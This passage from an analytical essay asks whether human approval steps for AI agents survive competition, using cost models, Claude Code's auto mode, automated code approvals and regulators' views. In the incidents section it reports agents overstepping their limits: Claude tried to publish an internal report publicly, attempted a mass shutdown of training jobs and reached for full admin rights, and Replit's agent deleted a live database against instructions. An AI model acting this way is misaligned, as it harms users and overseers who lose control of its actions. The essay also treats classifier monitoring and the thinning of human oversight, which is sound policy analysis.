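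The publication's effect will depend on what supervisors do with it. Davidson (2026) reports in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* that lawyers expect action and warn that enforcement could follow failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. According to Legal 500, the FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports could reveal more than approval logs. If a bank's agent nearly sends £2 million to the wrong account, the report should explain whether a reviewer caught the error or the bank was lucky.

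### Which duties keep their substance

Outside testing has the strongest evidence behind it. With the affidavits, Cigna's refusals and the New York audits, no outsider routinely compared the document with the work. Under Sarbanes-Oxley an outsider does, and the studies of exempt companies and uninspected auditors both suggest that reporting gets worse without outside checks. The tester has to examine the files, though, because a New York official who only checks whether a bias audit is on a website learns nothing about the hiring.

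Personal liability helps only if it falls on someone who can change the process. Stephan took a legal risk by signing statements that courts would treat as sworn evidence, but he kept signing because his employer had organised the work that way. The chief executive and finance chief who certify a company's controls can hire more reviewers or slow the agent down, and so can a senior manager at a UK bank. Even so, prosecuting them may not lead to a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for certifying false accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, was acquitted in 2005 although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

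Organisations that comply on paper often measure a lot. Cigna, for example, could calculate how quickly its doctors worked. The useful number is the rate of errors that get past the reviewer, but companies seldom measure it unless forced to. Under the 2012 mortgage settlement, an independent monitor tested samples of the banks' files against 29 measures, most of which allowed errors in no more than 5 per cent of cases. The monitor reported in 2013 that most of the banks had failed at least one measure.

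Enforcement can backfire if it punishes candour. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, 2015) examined companies that had corrected their accounts. Those that had honestly reported weak controls beforehand were no less likely to face lawsuits than those that had kept quiet, and in some respects were more likely to face penalties. If a company tests its clerks and finds that they catch 14 of every 100 bad invoices, a claimant's lawyer could use that record against it. Regulators who want companies to run such tests would have to treat those that find and fix problems more leniently than those that never test.

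### From affidavits to agents

These cases are known because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common paper compliance is. None of them involved an AI agent. Stephan's affidavits were paper documents, and Cigna described its software as a simple sorting tool. But the cases do show that qualified people will sign thousands of decisions they haven't examined if their employer organises the work that way. An agent that produces work faster than any department could will add to the pressure to sign without checking.

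Agents also make paper compliance easier to detect. Establishing how Stephan worked took sworn testimony, whereas a decision record shows that a clerk opened an item for nine seconds. An auditor could list every approval under 15 seconds in a few minutes, and the company could plant false invoices at almost no cost to see whether clerks catch them. Clerks may learn to leave items open without reading them, so planted invoices are a better test than viewing time. But the duties on most agents don't require auditors to ask for either check.

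It also matters whether the person harmed will notice. A supplier who hasn't been paid will complain within weeks, which gives the company some independent check on its invoice agent even if its approvals are worthless. A rejected job applicant usually sees only a polite email, can't tell whether a recruiter read the application, and has little reason to complain. Paper compliance could therefore last much longer with hiring agents, which are the ones the AI Act's oversight duties cover.

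## Whether demand survives competition from more autonomous products

The fourth premise is that companies will keep buying approval steps and audit trails even when a vendor offers them an agent that works well with fewer. Audit trails cost so little that a faster competing product gives buyers hardly any reason to drop them. Approval steps require paid staff time and delay work, so the finance department will eventually ask what they save.

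### The buyer's calculation

A company that cares only about money will keep an approval step as long as

losses avoided + expected penalties avoided > cost of review + cost of delay

An expected penalty is the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

For our invoice agent, approving all 10,000 invoices at two minutes each takes 333 hours a month. At £25 an hour, the clerk's time costs £8,333, or 83p per invoice. Suppose the wait for approval also costs £1,000 a month in missed early-payment discounts, and that two fraudulent invoices of £8,000 each get past the agent's own checks every month. If the clerk catches 14 per cent of them, about the rate in Anthropic's tester study, she saves £2,240 in an average month. The approval step then leaves the company £7,093 a month worse off, or about £85,000 a year. For the step to break even, she would have to catch 58 per cent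 of the frauds, or the average fraud would have to be about £33,000.

Reviewing only the exceptions is far cheaper. If the agent refers 3 per cent of invoices to the clerk, she needs ten hours a month to review them, which costs £250, and the delay costs perhaps £30 more. If one of the two frauds is among those 300 invoices, she saves £1,120 a month even at the same poor catch rate, so a company would keep this step without any law requiring it.

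A regulator could change the result for full approval by fining companies that don't have it. The table shows the expected penalty per year. The chances of being fined and the sizes of the fines are assumptions, like the prices and fraud figures above.

| Chance of a fine in a given year | Fine of £100,000 | Fine of £1 million | Fine of £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
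| 5% | £5,000 | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| 20% | £20,000 | £200,000 | £2 million |

Full approval breaks even only if the expected penalty is at least £85,000 a year, so it is worth keeping in only four of the nine cases. Exception review breaks even at a much lower penalty. If the agent improves until only one fraud every ten months gets past its checks, and that fraud has an even chance of being among the exceptions, the clerk's reviews save about £56 a month and cost £280. The company then loses about £2,700 a year on them, which is less than the expected penalty in eight of the nine cases.

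Better agents can therefore remove the commercial reason for even a cheap approval step, but a fairly modest threat of a fine can give companies another reason to keep it. Keeping an expensive step requires either a very large fine or frequent inspections. Companies can also make an expensive step cheap if inspectors check only that somebody signed. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each invoice then protects the company from the same fine for about £700 a month.

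### Claude Code stops asking

The most visible case of a more autonomous product replacing an approval step is in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team customers, who had to switch it on. Until then, users who wanted fewer prompts had to approve commands in advance or skip the checks. Anthropic released auto mode to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers and companies using Claude through the big cloud providers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

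On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change applied to their organisations. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reported on 23 November that auto mode was the default for Claude Code on every plan. Anthropic's documentation confirms this for sessions started in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor, unless the developer or her administrator has chosen another mode.

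Many users had stopped approving commands individually even before Anthropic changed the default. In June, 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules with nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic also makes a commercial argument for auto mode. It says that users at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and developers can raise their count by splitting one large change into three. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

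The claim would matter to a buyer even if it were only roughly true. Ten developers who cost £80,000 each would produce an extra £200,000 of work a year if 25 per cent more pull requests meant 25 per cent more output. That is well over twice the gap for the invoice agent, and nearly all of it comes from delay rather than time spent clicking. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Approval steps therefore become more expensive as agents get better at long tasks, because an agent that could have worked all night stops in the evening to ask about a folder and waits for an answer.

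### The enterprise exception

The August exception for enterprises was meant to give administrators time to evaluate the feature, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). This is a more modest reason than another possible explanation, that large companies wanted to keep their approval steps. The exception had ended by 23 November, so it lasted little more than three months.

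Anthropic has also given enterprises extra time for a change that had little to do with approvals. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026), Anthropic combined its chat product with its agent for office work. It left the combined version off at first for existing enterprise customers and planned to turn it on by default about three weeks later. Anthropic seems to delay new defaults for large customers in general, so the delay for auto mode is weak evidence that they value human approval.

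Organisations whose accounts Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, are an exception and still start in manual mode. This default may not reflect lasting demand from a regulated group, because any developer there can switch to auto mode with a keystroke unless an administrator has disabled it, and HIPAA doesn't require a person to approve an agent's commands. Anthropic may be cautious about sending health data through a second model.

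Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of enterprise administrators who have disabled auto mode, which would be the best evidence. The available examples come from customers Anthropic chose to feature. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The engineers hated approval prompts, but Nuro's security and legal concerns ruled out skipping them all. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but one of its managers set his own agent to ask before it sends emails or messages to other people.

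At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, an engineer turns off auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each step himself. He told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". These customers have kept approval where a mistake would be costly or hard to undo, which is roughly what the calculation for the invoice agent suggests. They would probably keep it even without a legal duty.

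### When an automated approval counts

A company may also keep its approval rule but let software give the approval. On 24 November, Pogorelec's (2026) *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* reported the beta release of Anthropic agents that review pull requests, fix problems and approve changes under a team's policy. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic acknowledged that "most teams want a person to approve every change", but argued that this is hard to keep up with when agents write the code.

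GitHub, where many companies keep their code, lets a company block a change until a reviewer approves it. Listed companies often use this kind of review as a Sarbanes-Oxley control over changes to their accounting software. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that where a GitHub rule requires one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy it. A team can therefore keep its rule and have a recorded approval on every change without a person reviewing any of the changes.

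The team sets the details in a policy file, which might require two people for billing code and one for test data. But the author of a change can count as one of the required people, so a change that requires one person may involve nobody else. If the policy requires nobody, an agent's change can go through with no human review. Claude can even approve a change that no human or automated reviewer has examined, because giving it permission to approve doesn't start a review. Anyone who can add the policy file to the main version of the code can turn the feature on, provided the organisation meets the prerequisites.

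Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in a mode that only shows what the policy would decide, and it warns that the tools may miss bugs and security flaws. It also reports that its own Claude Code team, where Claude's review is one layer of a broader process, more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. If merged pull requests exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team still reverted 20 per cent more changes in total, and that count leaves out any mistakes it did not notice.

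Auditors may not accept a model's approval as segregation of duties, especially when the same model wrote the code. If they do accept it, demand for human approval will fall without any change in the law.

European payment law offers a more careful precedent. Since 2019, customers have had to confirm many online payments with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. A payment company may skip this step for card payments of up to €100 if its automated analysis finds the payment low-risk and its fraud rate for such payments is no higher than 0.13 per cent. For payments of up to €500, the fraud limit is 0.01 per cent. A company whose fraud rate exceeds the limit loses the exemption. An auditor could similarly let our invoice agent pay without a clerk's approval while losses, measured partly with planted invoices, stay below an agreed rate.

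### Lawmakers and regulators with second thoughts

Lawmakers can also remove the expected penalty by delaying or narrowing the duty. The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for hiring and credit agents by 16 months, so the expected penalty for breaking them is zero until December 2027. Sarbanes-Oxley shows that a duty can keep narrowing for years. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's test of controls for small companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Each exemption saved companies money immediately, while the errors that auditors would have found were harder to see.

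Regulators have begun to doubt whether the approval step is practical for agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She had just discussed agents that trade in financial markets and agents that shop. Consumers so far mostly let agents recommend things and then pay for them themselves. Companies are trying to automate that final step so that someone could ask an agent to refill the fridge, which would save little effort if the person had to approve every item.

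Breeden's remark concerns approval of every action, so it doesn't rule out approval of some. She said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. She did not conclude that companies should have fewer duties. For trading, she raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. For payments, she asked how customers can securely authorise an agent to make many purchases, and who should bear the loss when one is wrong. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) describes the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

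Financial firms had already raised the same doubt at the Bank of England's roundtables, though most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a June meeting that Breeden co-chaired, with members from banks, insurers and technology companies. Members said that firms rely widely on human approval but it may not be practical in all contexts. They suggested more testing instead, including war games in which firms try to anticipate how a system could fail. According to the minutes, these views are not the policy of the Bank or the FCA.

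Where volumes are large, the arithmetic supports firms' claim that approval steps are impractical, though these firms would save money by dropping them. Breeden, who has no similar interest, also has doubts about the steps. If the Bank acts on her doubts, UK financial firms will probably need fewer approval steps and more spending limits, stop controls and tests. They would still need audit trails, because nobody can settle a dispute over an agent's purchase without knowing what the customer authorised.

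### Rules that bind every rival

Competition reduces demand for human approval most easily when only some competitors must have it. A company that handles invoices for other businesses and pays 83p per invoice for human approval will lose customers to one that pays 2.5p per invoice because it reviews only exceptions. If the law required both to approve every invoice, both would charge more, and neither would lose customers to the other.

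The European payment rule added a step at which customers might abandon their purchase, so online shops disliked it. It works partly because shops couldn't avoid that step by switching to a European payment company that ignored the rule. Payment companies could still compete by reducing fraud enough to qualify for the exemption.

Few rules for agents cover every competitor in a market. Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies listed in the United States, but a private competitor can run the same invoice agent without its controls. California's rule on medical necessity covers health insurers across the state, so none can gain an advantage there by letting an agent refuse care on its own. Common standards for vendors could have a similar effect without a new law. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree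 minimum standards for AI suppliers. Such standards would protect approval steps only if the firms included them, and these firms seem more interested in testing and monitoring.

### Managers and insurers

Personal liability gives a manager a reason to keep approval steps that her company would drop. Removing full approval might save our company £85,000 a year, but the senior manager who is responsible for payments and makes the decision would receive little of that. If a fraud led to a regulatory ban, she could lose her career, so even a small chance of one is a reason for her to keep the steps.

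That reason could weaken, however, because UK senior managers must take reasonable steps, and what counts as reasonable depends on the evidence. A manager who keeps a human approver after reading that an automated check catches far more of the dangerous actions may have to defend that choice too. Her safest option is probably to use both, with a person approving the few payments that matter most, and to keep good records of why she chose those payments.

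Insurers may be better than regulators at enforcing a specific check. Some policies against payment fraud cover a transfer to a new bank account only if someone first verified the change, such as by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had. A regulator might never inspect the accounts department, but an insurer will almost certainly look at the file when the company claims for a large loss. If the company has no record of the call, it may have to bear the £8,000 loss itself.

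It is unclear whether a call by an AI agent would satisfy such a condition. Insurers might accept one if their claims data showed that agents were as good as people at spotting impostors, which would again let an automated check replace a person. Some insurers are cautious for now. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered exclusions for certain liabilities arising from generative AI. A company whose policy contains such an exclusion risks more of its own money when it lets an agent act alone.

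### What incidents make companies buy

Incidents raise the expected loss, so they should strengthen demand for controls of some kind. Anthropic describes three incidents inside the company that auto mode stopped. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it attempted a mass shutdown that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

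These examples come from Anthropic, which is promoting the check that caught them. Mistakes like these can frighten a buyer into keeping a person involved. Anthropic instead concludes that a classifier should examine every action, because a tired developer might have approved all three. A buyer who accepts this will spend more on safety after an incident but buy fewer approval steps.

Attacks from outside seem to have a similar effect. PYMNTS found that 57.1 per cent of companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion reported incidents or losses involving hostile bots and agents, compared with 32.4 per cent of those with revenue between $50 million and $250 million. These figures cover attacks on companies rather than mistakes by their own agents, and larger companies may attract or detect more attacks. PYMNTS recommends verifying who is behind an agent, limiting what it may do and monitoring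 its behaviour. A purchasing agent, for example, needs a defined spending authority that the business can check as the agent acts, but none of these measures requires a person to approve each purchase.

Vendors can add other safeguards when approval alone seems inadequate, as the software company Replit did after an earlier accident. In July 2025 its coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it not to make changes. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and by working on a mode in which users could plan without letting the agent touch their code. The separation protects a customer even if he approves a bad command without reading it.

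Incidents probably keep companies paying for controls, but mainly for whichever control looks most likely to have prevented the last accident. Demand for approval steps will rise when a person would plainly have noticed the problem, such as a £2 million payment to an unknown company, but much less when the damage came from one command among hundreds.

### Losing safety and losing authority

Suppose a new automated check catches nine in ten of the frauds that reach it, while the clerk catches one or two in ten. A company that replaced her with the check would be safer because it would make fewer bad payments. But it would give up some human authority, meaning a person's ability to refuse a payment for her own reasons, including ones nobody wrote into the software.

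A finance manager might pay a small supplier early because she knows it is short of cash, or hold a payment because she has heard that a supplier mistreats its workers. In either case, the agent's original proposal contains no error for an automated check to catch. The users who reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans may often be using this kind of judgement. An approval step can therefore be valuable even if the approver is poor at finding mistakes.

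A clerk with ten seconds per invoice has little real authority. She can refuse any payment in principle, but she rarely knows enough about one to want to refuse it. If the company removes her, it mostly loses the possibility that she would refuse if things changed. If new owners told the agent to pay every small supplier two months late, an automated check would confirm that the agent was following its instructions. A clerk might object, ask who had decided this or warn a supplier.

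Employers and Anthropic also make some decisions that developers used to make, though their rules may well prevent harm. In Claude Code, an administrator can set rules that developers can't override. Anthropic maintains the classifier and can turn auto mode off remotely. In many sessions the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code blocks an action if the server fails to return a verdict. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A developer who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

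Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment applies even if the automated checks work well. A company could replace its clerk and later its finance manager with software that makes fewer mistakes, and be safer after each change. But after both changes, nobody would be left to refuse a payment that passed the software's checks.

Whether a legal duty survives better automation may depend on its purpose, which can be to prevent errors or to keep a person accountable. If a rule exists only to prevent errors, its supporters will struggle to defend it once an automated check prevents more errors than a person does. California's rule on medical necessity has a second justification, since a patient can reasonably want a clinician to answer for a refusal of care even if software would make fewer mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is harder to classify. Its stated aim is to prevent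 or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a good automated check might do better than a person. But it also requires that people have certain abilities, including the power to disregard or reverse the system's output. A vendor with excellent test results could use the stated aim to argue for a weaker rule, but until lawmakers changed the text, it would still have to build a product that a person can overrule.
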